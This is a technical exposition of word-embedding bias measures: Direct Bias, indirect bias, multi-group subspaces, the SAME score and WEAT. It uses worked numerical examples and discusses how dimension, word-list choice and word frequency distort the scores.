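*The SAME score* (2022) points out that Bolukbasi and colleagues used Direct Bias only in a preliminary experiment to show that bias was present, and did not evaluate their debiasing method with it. Others have since used it as a measure in its own right. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, reports it alongside WEAT and an analogy test in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025).

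### The effect of dimension

The Direct Bias that random directions produce depends on the number of dimensions. It is 0.113 for 50 dimensions, 0.080 for 100 and 0.046 for 300. A Direct Bias of 0.08 in a 100-dimensional embedding is therefore no higher than the random value.

Trained embeddings show a similar decline. In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) trained skip-gram vectors of different sizes on the same sample of 23,000 Wikipedia articles. Direct Bias for a list of professions fell towards zero as the number of dimensions grew. The average size of the cosine between random words fell too, so they attribute the decline to the behaviour of cosine similarity in high dimensions rather than to a real reduction in bias.

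In public GloVe embeddings, the choice of dimension often changed the Direct Bias score more than the choice of training text did. Which text scored as more biased, Twitter or Wikipedia, could change with the dimension. The ranking of professions by bias was more stable, and was largely the same across embeddings with 128 or more dimensions. Direct Bias values from embeddings with different dimensions should therefore not be compared directly, even when the word lists and the exponent are the same.

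### Choosing the neutral words

English has far fewer gendered words than neutral ones, so Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gendered words and treated everything else as neutral. They started from 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases in the Google News embedding, picked out those whose dictionary definitions contain a word such as "female", "man" or "sister", and reviewed the results by hand. They kept "mating" as neutral although its definition mentions a male and a female. They also kept "vest" as neutral because people of any gender may wear one, although the dictionary defines it as a men's undergarment. This left 218 gendered words. To cover all three million entries, they trained a classifier on these examples, which brought the total to 6,449.

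They say that the choice is subjective and should ideally suit the application. They had web search in mind and treated doubtful words as neutral. Even so, their gendered list includes "ballerina", "handyman" and "maid", which another researcher might put on a list of occupations. Such decisions can change the score. For example, adding ten job titles with a cosine of 0.6 to a list of 327 words that averages 0.08 would raise Direct Bias to 0.095.

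Occupations are only one possible list of neutral words. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) used 320 occupations from Bolukbasi's study, a separate list of 76 occupations, 230 adjectives, 10,000 frequent words and whole vocabularies. They trained each embedding 32 times with different random seeds and found that most words kept similar signed scores. Very unstable scores were about ten times as common in the full vocabulary as among the frequent words. Instability matters more for Direct Bias than for a signed average, where random errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Direct Bias takes absolute values, which makes all the errors positive, so a list of rare words may look more biased simply because its vectors are noisier.

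The frequency of the neutral words could also affect Direct Bias. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) randomly shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia, which destroyed every real association but kept each word's frequency. They trained new embeddings on five shuffled versions and compared each word's average cosine with eight female words to its average cosine with eight male words. Frequent words were still closer to the male words, and the difference grew with frequency. This is probably because the male words are more common in the corpus, where "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. Valentini and colleagues did not compute Direct Bias, but their score is proportional to a word's cosine with an average male–female direction. If Direct Bias used such a direction, a list of frequent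 words could get a clearly positive score from text that contains no stereotypes.

Even a word's grammatical form can affect which way it leans. Zhang and colleagues found that with the pair she–he, "surgeon" leans male and "surgeons" leans female. Direct Bias would not register this reversal if the two cosines differed only in sign.

One way to handle the uncertainty is to treat any word list as a sample from a larger set of reasonable words. Mirzaev and colleagues repeatedly resampled both the neutral words and the group words, and recomputed Direct Bias for 200-dimensional GloVe embeddings of several Reddit forums. The politics forum had a higher average score than the pictures forum, but the difference was well within the variation from resampling. The programming forum scored higher than the politics forum by more than resampling could explain. A single Direct Bias value for each forum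 would not be enough to distinguish these two cases.

### Agreement with human judgements

The best early evidence that these cosines measure stereotypes comes from crowd ratings. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten workers to judge whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, then compared the ratings with each occupation's projection onto the she–he direction. The rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 would mean that both put the occupations in the same order. This is a moderate relationship, and many occupations ranked differently in the two orderings. The occupations with the most extreme projections were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" toward "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" toward "he".

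They also projected the occupations onto the she–he direction in a GloVe embedding of web text. The projections in the two embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.81, and they concluded that the stereotypes were not an artefact of one corpus or training method. The correlation is good evidence against a quirk of Google News or word2vec, but weaker evidence against an artefact that both embeddings share, such as the frequency effect that Valentini and colleagues found in both skip-gram and GloVe vectors.

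Both correlations use the signed projections of individual words, not the averaged score. Halving every projection would halve Direct Bias at c = 1 but leave both rank correlations unchanged. The ratings support using the vectors to order occupations from female to male, but they do not show that an embedding with a Direct Bias of 0.08 is more stereotyped than one with 0.06.

### Indirect bias

Direct Bias compares each neutral word with g but doesn't compare neutral words with each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues recognised this limit when they introduced the measure. They imagine deleting every gendered word from an embedding, and note that "receptionist" would still be closer to "softball" than to "football", partly because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations. They call this indirect bias.

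To measure it for two neutral words w and v of length 1, they remove the component along g from each, leaving w⊥ and v⊥. They rescale what is left to length 1 and calculate how much of the original similarity has disappeared:

β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w · v)

As measured by β, gender accounts for 67% of the similarity between "softball" and "receptionist" and 35% of the similarity between "softball" and "waitress". For "softball" and "pitcher", β is −1%, as expected, because "pitcher" is a softball term.

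The percentage can be high even when neither word is strongly gendered. Suppose two words each have a cosine of 0.3 with g and a cosine of 0.13 with each other. Removing the gender component leaves an inner product of 0.13 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.04, and rescaling raises this to 0.04/0.91 = 0.044. β is then (0.13 − 0.044)/0.13, or 66%. It is high mainly because the words were not very similar to begin with, and β becomes unstable when w · v is close to zero.

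Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics* gives a simpler formula, which divides the product of the two words' cosines with g by w · v. In this example it gives 69%, close to the original formula's result. The two formulas differ more clearly when a word is compared with itself. β is then always zero, while the simpler formula gives the word's squared cosine with g, or 9% for a cosine of 0.3.

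Direct Bias would include the female leanings of "receptionist" and "softball" if both words were on the neutral list, but it would not show that those leanings draw the two words together. β measures this effect, but only the part along g. If the vectors also encode gender in other directions, two words can be close because of gender even when β is zero.

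## Direct Bias with more than two groups

Two groups differ along a line, so one direction can be enough to compare them. Three groups usually form a triangle, and no single direction can represent all its sides. Direct Bias therefore needs a subspace with several dimensions for race, religion or nationality, and adding dimensions changes what a given score means.

### Three groups and one direction

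Take three invented group words whose vectors have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart in a plane: church = (1, 0), mosque = (−0.5, 0.866) and synagogue = (−0.5, −0.866). They form one defining set. Their average is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing. For a direction in the plane at an angle φ from church, the squared projections of the three words add up to

cos²φ + cos²(φ − 120°) + cos²(φ + 120°) = 3/2

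whatever φ is. PCA looks for the direction with the largest spread, but here every direction in the plane has the same spread, so any of them qualifies as the first principal component. Which one the software returns depends on rounding errors and the details of its algorithm.

The score depends on the direction the first component happens to take. Suppose the neutral word "baker" points the same way as church. Its absolute cosine with the first component is |cos φ|, where φ is the angle between church and the component. This is 1 if the component is parallel to church, 0 if it is perpendicular, and between 0 and 1 otherwise.

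Real vectors are never exactly 120 degrees apart, but the first component is also unstable when the angles are close to 120. If mosque and synagogue each lie 119 degrees from church, the vertical spread is 1.53 and the horizontal spread is 1.47, so the first component is vertical and baker scores 0. At 121 degrees the two spreads swap and baker scores 1, even though its cosine with mosque has only changed from −0.485 to −0.515.

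Even a stable first component would not capture one of the contrasts. The three groups sit at 1, −0.5 and −0.5 along the horizontal direction, so mosque and synagogue have the same value. A word that points straight up has a cosine of 0.87 with mosque and −0.87 with synagogue, but its score is zero.

The first principal component dominates more for some kinds of group words than for others. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019) computed principal components of GloVe vectors for several kinds. For words for religious adherents, such as "Catholic", the second and third principal values were 0.71 and 0.59 times the first. If these are singular values, their squares measure spread, so the second direction has about half the spread of the first. The second value was 0.57 times the first for gendered words and only 0.45 times for nationalities,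 although there are far more than two nationalities. The number of groups alone therefore doesn't determine how dominant the first component will be.

A dominant component can still be unstable. Dev and colleagues computed the first component from eight randomly chosen words, and its cosine with the component from the full list was 0.72 for religion and 0.56 for nationality. They see "a clear correlation" in both cases, but a cosine of 0.56 is an angle of 56 degrees, which is large for a direction meant to define the bias, especially since the full list includes the eight words.

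### A subspace from larger defining sets

Manzini and colleagues handle several groups by adding one word per group to each defining set. A set for religion might be {church, mosque, synagogue}. They subtract each set's average from its members, as in the two-group case, and build the bias subspace from the first k components of

PCA( ⋃ᵢ ⋃_{w in Dᵢ} (w − μᵢ) )

where the union signs mean that the centred vectors from all the sets go into one pool.

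This is a small change, because Bolukbasi and colleagues already allowed sets of any size. One difference is that their matrix C divides each set's contribution by the number of words in the set, while the pooled version weights every word equally, so a set of five words has more influence than a set of two. The two versions give the same components when all sets are the same size.

With n groups, n − 1 is a reasonable starting value for k. The centred vectors in a set of n words add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 dimensions. If the groups differed in exactly the same way in every set, n − 1 components would capture all the differences. In real data, the differences vary from set to set, which spreads them over more dimensions. Manzini and colleagues suggest choosing k by inspecting the eigenvalues, which measure the spread along each component, or by setting a threshold.

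Their appendix tests the choice indirectly. They trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences by US Reddit users and measured how far each profession leaned towards "jew", "christian" or "muslim". Then they counted how many of each profession's 100 nearest neighbours leaned the same way. The table gives the correlation between these two quantities after they removed k components from the embedding.

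| Religion word | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jew | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.718 | 0.736 |
| christian | 0.925 | 0.835 | 0.825 | 0.832 |
| muslim | 0.858 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.712 |

Removing the second component lowered the correlation for all three words, while removing the third made almost no difference or raised it slightly. This fits k = n − 1 = 2 for three religions. The support is modest because every correlation stayed high, and removing the second component also had little effect for "christian".

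There is also some evidence that such a subspace affects software that uses the vectors. Dev and colleagues gave a model pairs of sentences such as "The evil person crashed a car" and "The Catholic person crashed a car", where neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. With GloVe vectors, the model correctly judged 77% of 1.1 million such pairs to be neutral. After they removed a two-dimensional religion subspace and retrained the model, the figure was 89%. They didn't report a version with one component, so we can't tell how much the second contributed.

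### The length of a projection

Bolukbasi and colleagues defined Direct Bias for a single direction g and used the k-dimensional subspace for debiasing. They remark that the gender subspace could have more than one dimension and that their analysis works with general subspaces, but they give no formula for the score in that case. Schröder and colleagues noticed the gap and suggested applying the subspace to Direct Bias. *The SAME score* has an explicit version:

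DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ_{w in N} ( √(cos(w, b₁)² + … + cos(w, b_k)²) )ᶜ

where b₁, …, b_k are the first k principal components and k = n − 1 for n groups.

The square root is the length of the word vector's projection onto the subspace, by Pythagoras' theorem, when the vector is scaled to length 1. When k = 1, this length is the absolute cosine with g, so the original score is a special case of the formula.

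The projection's length depends on the subspace but not on the axes we use to describe it, which solves the problem with the three religions. We can give baker a third coordinate, since most of a real word's vector lies outside the bias subspace. Its vector becomes (0.3, 0, 0.954), while church, mosque and synagogue stay in the plane of the first two coordinates. With k = 1, baker can score anything from 0 to 0.3, depending on which component the software returns, but with k = 2 it always scores 0.3.

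The choice of subspace is arbitrary again if the k components kept include some, but not all, of those with equal spread. Four groups at the corners of a regular tetrahedron have three equal components, so keeping two means choosing a plane arbitrarily. The religion words in GloVe are close enough to this case to be a concern, since their second and third principal values are 0.71 and 0.59 times the first.

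Even k = n − 1 doesn't guarantee that the components separate the groups. *The SAME score* uses 14 defining sets for five religions in its experiments. The centred vectors of 14 five-word sets can span up to 56 dimensions, and Direct Bias uses PCA to keep the four with the largest spread. As in the earlier counterexample with two pairs, these four may reflect variation between sets in how the groups differ, rather than the average differences between the groups.

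The formula also assumes that the components are at right angles. Components from a single PCA always are, but some researchers build a subspace from separate PCAs. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) describes a debiasing method based on warmth and competence, two dimensions that psychologists use to describe stereotypes about many groups. For each dimension, it runs a PCA on the differences within 15 word pairs, such as genuine–fake for warmth and able–unable for competence. Anyone using these two directions in the Direct Bias formula would have to remove their overlap first. If their cosine were 0.5, a word halfway between them would have a cosine of 0.87 with each, and the formula would give 1.22, even though a projection can't be longer than the vector itself.

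### Which group a word leans towards

With two groups, taking the absolute value discards only a sign. With three or more groups, the projection's length discards a whole direction. Here are baker and two more invented words, gardener = (−0.15, 0.26, 0.954) and plumber = (−0.3, 0, 0.954):

| Word | cos with church | cos with mosque | cos with synagogue | Length of projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
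| baker | 0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| gardener | −0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| plumber | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Baker leans towards church and gardener towards mosque. Plumber leans away from church, towards the other two equally. All three have the same score.

With two genders, the ends of the bias direction correspond to extreme male and extreme female terms, but a subspace for several groups has no such ends. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they can calculate the magnitude of a word's bias in their subspace but "cannot measure extremes of each class".

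The concession is broader than necessary, because the paper's appendix contains a partial remedy. To find the words most biased towards each religion, it takes the direction from the average of a defining set to one of its members and projects words onto it. In the symmetrical example these directions are the group vectors themselves, so the method reproduces the three columns of cosines in the table. Each word then needs one number per group instead of a single number, but those numbers show which group the word is biased towards.

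Averaging those numbers over a list also helps separate skew from stereotype in the narrow sense. If a list consists of baker, gardener and a third word that leans equally far towards synagogue, the average for every group is zero. If all three words lean like baker, the averages are 0.30, −0.15 and −0.15. Direct Bias with c = 1 is 0.30 for both lists.

### Higher scores from more dimensions

Adding a component to the subspace adds a squared cosine under the root, so each word's score can only rise or stay the same, even if the component has nothing to do with the groups.

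We can calculate how much of a score to expect from random directions. By the same symmetry argument as for one direction, the squared length of a random vector's projection averages k/d, where d is the number of dimensions of the embedding. For c = 1 we need the average of the length itself, which for large d is close to

√2 · Γ((k + 1)/2) / (Γ(k/2) · √d)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. For k = 1 this is the earlier √(2/(πd)). In 300 dimensions it gives the following values:

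| Groups | k | Direct Bias of random vectors, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.109 |

Scores for gender and for five religions are not on the same scale. A score of 0.08 for two genders is well above what random directions would produce for two groups, while a score of 0.10 for five religions is slightly below what they would produce for five. Someone who compared the two scores directly would wrongly conclude that the embedding has more religious bias than gender bias.

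Scores computed with different k aren't comparable, even though they all range from 0 to 1, because k affects where unbiased words tend to fall in that range. Setting k = n − 1 allows a fair comparison between Direct Bias and SAME on the same groups, which is why the SAME paper uses it.

With c = 2, one can correct the score by dividing it by k, so that random vectors average 1/d whatever the number of groups. With c = 1, one can divide by the value in the table. As with one direction, a large sample of common words scored on the same subspace would make a better baseline.

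### SAME: mean differences instead of principal components

SAME stands for "Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings". Like Direct Bias, it projects neutral words onto a bias direction or subspace, but it builds that subspace from the average vector of each group.

With two groups A and B, we scale every group word to length 1 and average within each group to get â and b̂. A word's average cosine with group A is then the inner product of â with the word scaled to length 1, so the difference between its average cosines is

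s(w, A) − s(w, B) = (w/‖w‖) · (â − b̂)

SAME divides this by the distance between the two averages:

SAME(w) = (s(w, A) − s(w, B)) / ‖â − b̂‖ = cos(w, â − b̂)

The score for a list is the average of the absolute values. For a single pair, SAME and Direct Bias use the same direction and give the same score. In the earlier counterexample with two pairs, SAME gives 0 to the word that scored 1 on Direct Bias, and 1 to the word that scored 0.

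Dividing by the distance keeps SAME between −1 and 1 in every embedding. Without this division, the largest possible difference would depend on how far apart an embedding places the groups. Schröder and colleagues report this distance for 25 gender pairs in ten language models, with values from 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 for XLNet. The XLNet figure can't be right under this definition, since two averages of vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. Schröder and colleagues may not have scaled the vectors to length 1, which would make the figures poor evidence about cosines, but the algebra doesn't depend on them.

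For n groups, SAME takes one group as the reference, with average â₀, and calculates the n − 1 differences âᵢ − â₀. These differences are usually not at right angles, so the next step removes their overlaps one at a time:

b₁ = (â₁ − â₀) / ‖â₁ − â₀‖

b′ᵢ = (âᵢ − â₀) − Σ_{j<i} ((âᵢ − â₀) · bⱼ) bⱼ,  bᵢ = b′ᵢ / ‖b′ᵢ‖

If b′ᵢ is zero, the group adds no new dimension and we leave it out. A word's coordinates are its cosines with b₁, b₂ and so on, and its score is the length of that list of coordinates:

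SAME(w) = √(cos(w, b₁)² + … + cos(w, b_{n−1})²)

The score for the list is the average over its neutral words. SAME therefore needs only one list of neutral words and accepts any number of groups, whereas WEAT needs two lists and compares two groups (its variant gWEAT allows more).

The total doesn't depend on the reference group. The difference between any two averages is âᵢ − âⱼ = (âᵢ − â₀) − (âⱼ − â₀), so the differences from one reference span the same subspace as the differences from another, and the length of a projection depends only on the subspace. The coordinates do depend on the reference, and also on the order of the remaining groups. Baker shows both effects:

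| Reference | Order of the others | First coordinate | Second coordinate | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| church | mosque, synagogue | −0.26 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| mosque | church, synagogue | 0.26 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| mosque | synagogue, church | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

*The SAME score* presents these coordinates as a major benefit because each one is supposed to show how the word relates to the two groups behind its axis, but only the first coordinate does this. In the table's first row, the second axis starts as synagogue minus church. Removing its overlap with mosque minus church makes it point from the midpoint of church and mosque towards synagogue, so the −0.15 compares synagogue with both of the other groups. The paper does warn that when directions correlate, the earliest one takes all of the shared part, and it recommends checking the correlations. The directions from the overall average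 in Manzini's appendix are easier to interpret because they need neither a reference group nor an order.

SAME satisfies Schröder's definition of an unbiased word exactly. A word scores zero if and only if it is orthogonal to every difference âᵢ − â₀, or equivalently, if it has equal average cosines with all the groups. Direct Bias is guaranteed to satisfy the definition only in special cases. One is a single defining set with one word per group. The centred words then span the same subspace as the differences, and with k = n − 1 the two scores are identical unless the words are in a degenerate position, such as on a line.

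The random values in the table above also apply to SAME, because they depend only on the number of dimensions. SAME can also exaggerate small differences between groups. Suppose three groups have the averages (0.1, 0), (0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.01), which lie almost on a line. With the first group as the reference, b₁ is horizontal. Removing the horizontal part of the other difference leaves (0, 0.01), which SAME scales to length 1 and uses as the second axis. A word pointing straight up has average cosines of 0, 0 and 0.01 with the three groups, so it is nearly unbiased, but its SAME score is 1.

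The 0.01 could easily be noise from the choice of group words. A threshold on the eigenvalues, as Manzini and colleagues suggest for PCA, would drop such an axis, whereas SAME drops it only if it is exactly zero. Reporting the length of each b′ᵢ before scaling would reveal the problem. With two groups, the equivalent is to report the distance between the averages. A difference of 0.02 between two cosines gives a SAME score of 0.025 if the averages are 0.8 apart, and 0.4 if they are 0.05 apart.

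## WEAT: a contrast between two sets of neutral words

WEAT uses two lists of neutral words, unlike Direct Bias and SAME, which use one. It needs the second list because it tests a specific claim, such as that maths words are associated with men and arts words with women. Its result is always relative, since it compares one list's associations with the other's. The definitions below follow *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), the final version of the paper that introduced the test.

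### The test step by step

Let X and Y be two lists of m neutral words each, and A and B two lists of group words. The per-word score is the difference between a word's average cosines with the two groups:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that w leans towards A. The effect size compares the average scores of the two lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y)

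Here is an invented example with m = 2, where X holds maths words and Y holds arts words:

| Word | he | man | she | woman | Per-word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| algebra | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| geometry | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| poetry | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| dance | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.07 |

The maths words average 0.06 and the arts words −0.06, a difference of 0.12. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.061, so d = 0.12/0.061 = 1.97.

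The last step is a permutation test. If it made no difference which words were in X and which in Y, other ways of dividing the same words into two equal lists would often produce a difference as large as the real one. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a larger difference. Four words allow six divisions, and none gives a larger difference than the real one, so the formula gives p = 0. This isn't strong evidence, because it means only that the real division gave the largest difference of the six. Counting the real division itself would give p = 1/6.

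Longer lists allow far more divisions, with 12,870 for eight words per list and about 126 trillion for 25. According to May, Wang and colleagues' supplementary materials for *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), Caliskan's program draws 100,000 divisions at random, fits a normal curve to the results and reads the p-value from the curve's tail. Using the fitted curve allows the program to report p-values far below one in 100,000.

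With a normal curve, the p-value follows from d and m alone. If σ is the standard deviation in the denominator of d, random divisions give differences with a standard deviation of 2σ/√(2m − 1). The real difference is therefore

z = (d/2) √(2m − 1)

standard deviations from zero. A p-value computed this way adjusts d for the number of words but adds no new information about the vectors. The formula also shows how large d can be by chance. With eight words per list, random divisions give effect sizes with a standard deviation of 0.52, so a d of 0.5 is unremarkable.

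### The original results

Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. They took their word lists from published studies that used the Implicit Association Test. Four of their ten results are:

| X and Y | A and B | Words in X | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant words | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
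| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant words | 32 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Male, female names | Career, family words | 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| Maths, arts words | Male, female terms | 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 |

The flower test checks the method, since hardly anyone disputes that people find flowers more pleasant than insects. All ten associations had the same direction as in the human studies. The p-values fit the formula above. For maths and arts, z is 2.05 and p is 0.020, or 0.017 if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by 15 instead of 16.

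The effect sizes are harder to interpret. In the human study of flowers and insects, d was 1.35, close to the 1.50 for GloVe. But the human figure is based on variation in people's reaction times, while WEAT's is based on variation among words. Caliskan and colleagues warn that the two are not directly comparable.

They also ran a related test on single occupations, dividing each word's score by the standard deviation of its cosines with the group words. Across 50 occupations, this score correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of US workers who were women. The result supports using the per-word score to order occupations, but it isn't evidence about d, which the calculation doesn't use.

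### Swapping the two kinds of word

In the maths and arts test, X and Y hold neutral words and A and B hold group words. In the tests with names, X and Y hold the names, which are group words, and A and B hold neutral words, such as those for career and family. Caliskan and colleagues always call the words in X and Y "targets" and those in A and B "attributes", so either label can refer to group words.

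The swap leaves the numerator of d unchanged. If x̂, ŷ, â and b̂ are the averages of the four lists after scaling every vector to length 1, the numerator is

(x̂ − ŷ) · (â − b̂)

and an inner product doesn't depend on the order of its two vectors. Responsibly's documentation derives nearly the same expression and describes WEAT as an association between two directions, whereas Direct Bias uses only one.

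The denominator does change, because it measures the spread of whichever words are in X and Y. After the roles are swapped in the example, each gender word's score is its average cosine with the maths words minus its average cosine with the arts words. "He" scores 0.12, "she" scores −0.12, and "man" and "woman" both score 0. The difference between the averages is still 0.12, but the standard deviation rises to 0.085, so d falls from 1.97 to 1.41 even though the sixteen cosines are the same. The permutation test also changes, because it now reshuffles the gender words. A paper that reports d should therefore say which words were in X and Y.

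### The range of the per-word score

By the same algebra as for SAME,

s(w, A, B) = (w/‖w‖) · (â − b̂) = cos(w, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖

The cosine is the word's SAME score. The length ‖â − b̂‖ is the distance between the two group averages. It is the same for every word in a model and sets the largest score any word can have.

In the first invented example, adding a common component cut the score of "nurse" from 0.336 to 0.055, mainly because the distance between "woman" and "man" fell from 1.2 to 0.31.

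Schröder and colleagues conclude that per-word scores are not comparable between models. These are the distances they report for all ten models:

| Model | Distance | Model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.198 | GPT | 0.728 |
| RoBERTa | 0.235 | GPT-2 | 0.842 |
| DistilBERT | 0.433 | BERT-large | 1.123 |
| ELECTRA | 0.518 | ALBERT | 1.123 |
| BERT-base | 0.568 | XLNet | 5.206 |

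XLNet's distance exceeds 2, the maximum for unit vectors, so Schröder and colleagues evidently didn't scale the vectors to length 1. The table therefore doesn't show how much the range of the score varies.

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) provide better evidence in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*. They found that random vectors have an average cosine of 0.059 in word2vec and 0.997 in GPT-2. Unit vectors with those cosines are 1.37 and 0.08 apart, respectively, so per-word scores can vary far less in GPT-2. Schröder's conclusion holds even though the table doesn't support it.

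### What the effect size depends on

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the dependence on ‖â − b̂‖, because that length multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally. To see what remains, let D be the difference between the two lists' average scores and V the average variance within a list. For lists of equal length, the variance of all the scores together is V + D²/4, so

d = D / √(V + D²/4)

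If V is zero, all the words in X have one score and all the words in Y have another, and d takes its extreme value of 2 or −2. Any variation within the lists brings d closer to zero.

Dividing every per-word score by ten divides D by ten and V by a hundred, so d stays the same. In the example, scores of 0.007, 0.005, −0.005 and −0.007 would still give d = 1.97. This makes d usable across models with different ranges, but a d near 2 can come from associations too small to matter. Reporting D alongside d would distinguish these from larger associations.

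Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change d either, so WEAT doesn't detect skew that the two lists share. For example, nurse and librarian are both skewed towards women, with scores of 0.336 and 0.263, yet d would be 2 if each were the only word on its list.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies WEAT to 20 "agentic" job postings, which stress qualities such as assertiveness, and 20 "communal" ones, which stress qualities such as care for others. From the effect size d, it infers that the communal postings are closer to female terms than to male ones. But d shows only that they are closer to female terms than the agentic postings are. The study also plots a score for each posting, and the signs of those scores could show whether the inference is correct.

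A d of zero doesn't show that the words are unbiased. Schröder and colleagues point out that if each list contains one word that leans strongly towards men and one that leans equally far towards women, the averages are equal and d is zero. If all the words have exactly the same score, d is 0/0, which is undefined. This is true even when every score is zero and a bias measure should report no bias. Real scores are never exactly equal, so in practice d magnifies whatever small differences remain.

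### Full separation with a low effect size

Suppose every word in X scores higher than every word in Y. A reader might expect d to be large, but one outlier can make it small. For a given D, d is lowest when the variance is highest, and the variance is highest when a single word accounts for the whole difference. (Variance is a convex function of the scores, so it reaches its maximum at such an extreme.) Give one word in X a score of 1 and all the other words scores of almost 0, with those in X very slightly higher. Then

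D = 1/m

σ² = (1/2m)(1 − 1/2m) = (2m − 1)/(4m²)

d = D/σ = 2/√(2m − 1)

This bound is 0.52 for m = 8 and 0.29 for m = 25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so two perfectly separated lists of 25 words can have a small effect size. The fitted p-value also fails, because z is exactly 1 at this bound, which gives p = 0.16 even though no other division of the words produces a larger difference. An exact count that includes the real division would give p = 1/12,870 for m = 8.

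The outlier could be a word such as "waitress" that a researcher left on a list of neutral occupations by mistake.

Schröder and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in DistilBERT. They compared two selections of stereotypically male and female job titles. In the smaller selection, the two groups' per-word scores were more clearly separated, but the effect size was lower.

Invented scores show how this can happen. In one case, four male-typed jobs score 0.50, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06, and four female-typed jobs all score −0.06. The groups don't overlap, and d is 1.30. In another, the male-typed jobs score 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and −0.01, and the female-typed jobs score −0.10, −0.10, −0.10 and 0.01. These groups overlap slightly and D is smaller, but d rises to 1.67 because the scores vary less within the groups overall.

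Large differences in the effect size d can still be informative. In GPT, the male and female job titles had similar scores and d was low, while in DistilBERT the two groups were separable or nearly so and d was high. Schröder and colleagues therefore recommend WEAT for confirming that a bias exists, but not for measuring its size.

### Frequency and the case for RIPA

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that WEAT "systematically overestimates bias". They call a word w unbiased with respect to two group words x and y if w is as common among the words around x as among those around y. If an embedding reproduced the text's statistics perfectly, such a word would have equal inner products with x and y. But WEAT uses cosines, which also divide by the lengths of x and y:

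cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) = (w · x / ‖w‖) (1/‖x‖ − 1/‖y‖)

Earlier work found that the squared length of a word's vector depends on the logarithm of the word's frequency. If x and y differ in frequency, their vectors differ in length, and an unbiased word appears biased. For example, if w has length 4, x and y have lengths 3 and 4, and both inner products with w are 6, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.375. The per-word score is their difference, 0.125, even though w is unbiased.

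So WEAT can show a bias that isn't in the text. "Overestimates" is stronger than the proof supports, because the same error can also hide a real bias in the opposite direction. The error partly cancels in the effect size, which doesn't change when both lists shift by the same amount. It remains when it differs between the lists, for instance when the words in X are more closely related to both groups than the words in Y.

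Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that the problem often goes unnoticed for gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" have roughly equal frequencies in most texts. They worry more about looser lists, such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

Frequency can matter a lot even for gender. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, deleted random Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until the word's count fell from about 12 million to one million, 100,000 or 10,000, while the count for "she" barely changed. They trained new embeddings on each version of the corpus and scored 4,384 words by their cosine with "she" minus their cosine with "he".

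With GloVe, frequent words moved towards the more frequent pronoun and rare words towards the rarer one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". With FastText, a relative of word2vec, every word eventually leaned female. WEAT's effect size would cancel much of a shift that affects all words, but it would not cancel the GloVe pattern if the words in one list are more frequent than those in the other. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the lists for frequency.

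Ethayarajh and colleagues' other objection concerns very short lists. With one word in X and one in Y, the standard deviation is half the difference between their scores, so the effect size d is always 2 or −2. When they compared "door" with "curtain", "door" was more male with "masculine" and "feminine" as the group words, but more female with "man" and "woman". The effect size was at its maximum both times, and they describe both results as highly significant because p was 0.

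The significance comes from the formula's strict inequality. Two words allow only two divisions, so p can only be 0 or 0.5, and counting the real division would turn the 0 into 0.5. The example is a good reason not to run WEAT on single words, but it has little bearing on the results of Caliskan and colleagues, who never used fewer than six words per list. The change of direction is more troubling because it came from swapping one reasonable pair of gender words for another.

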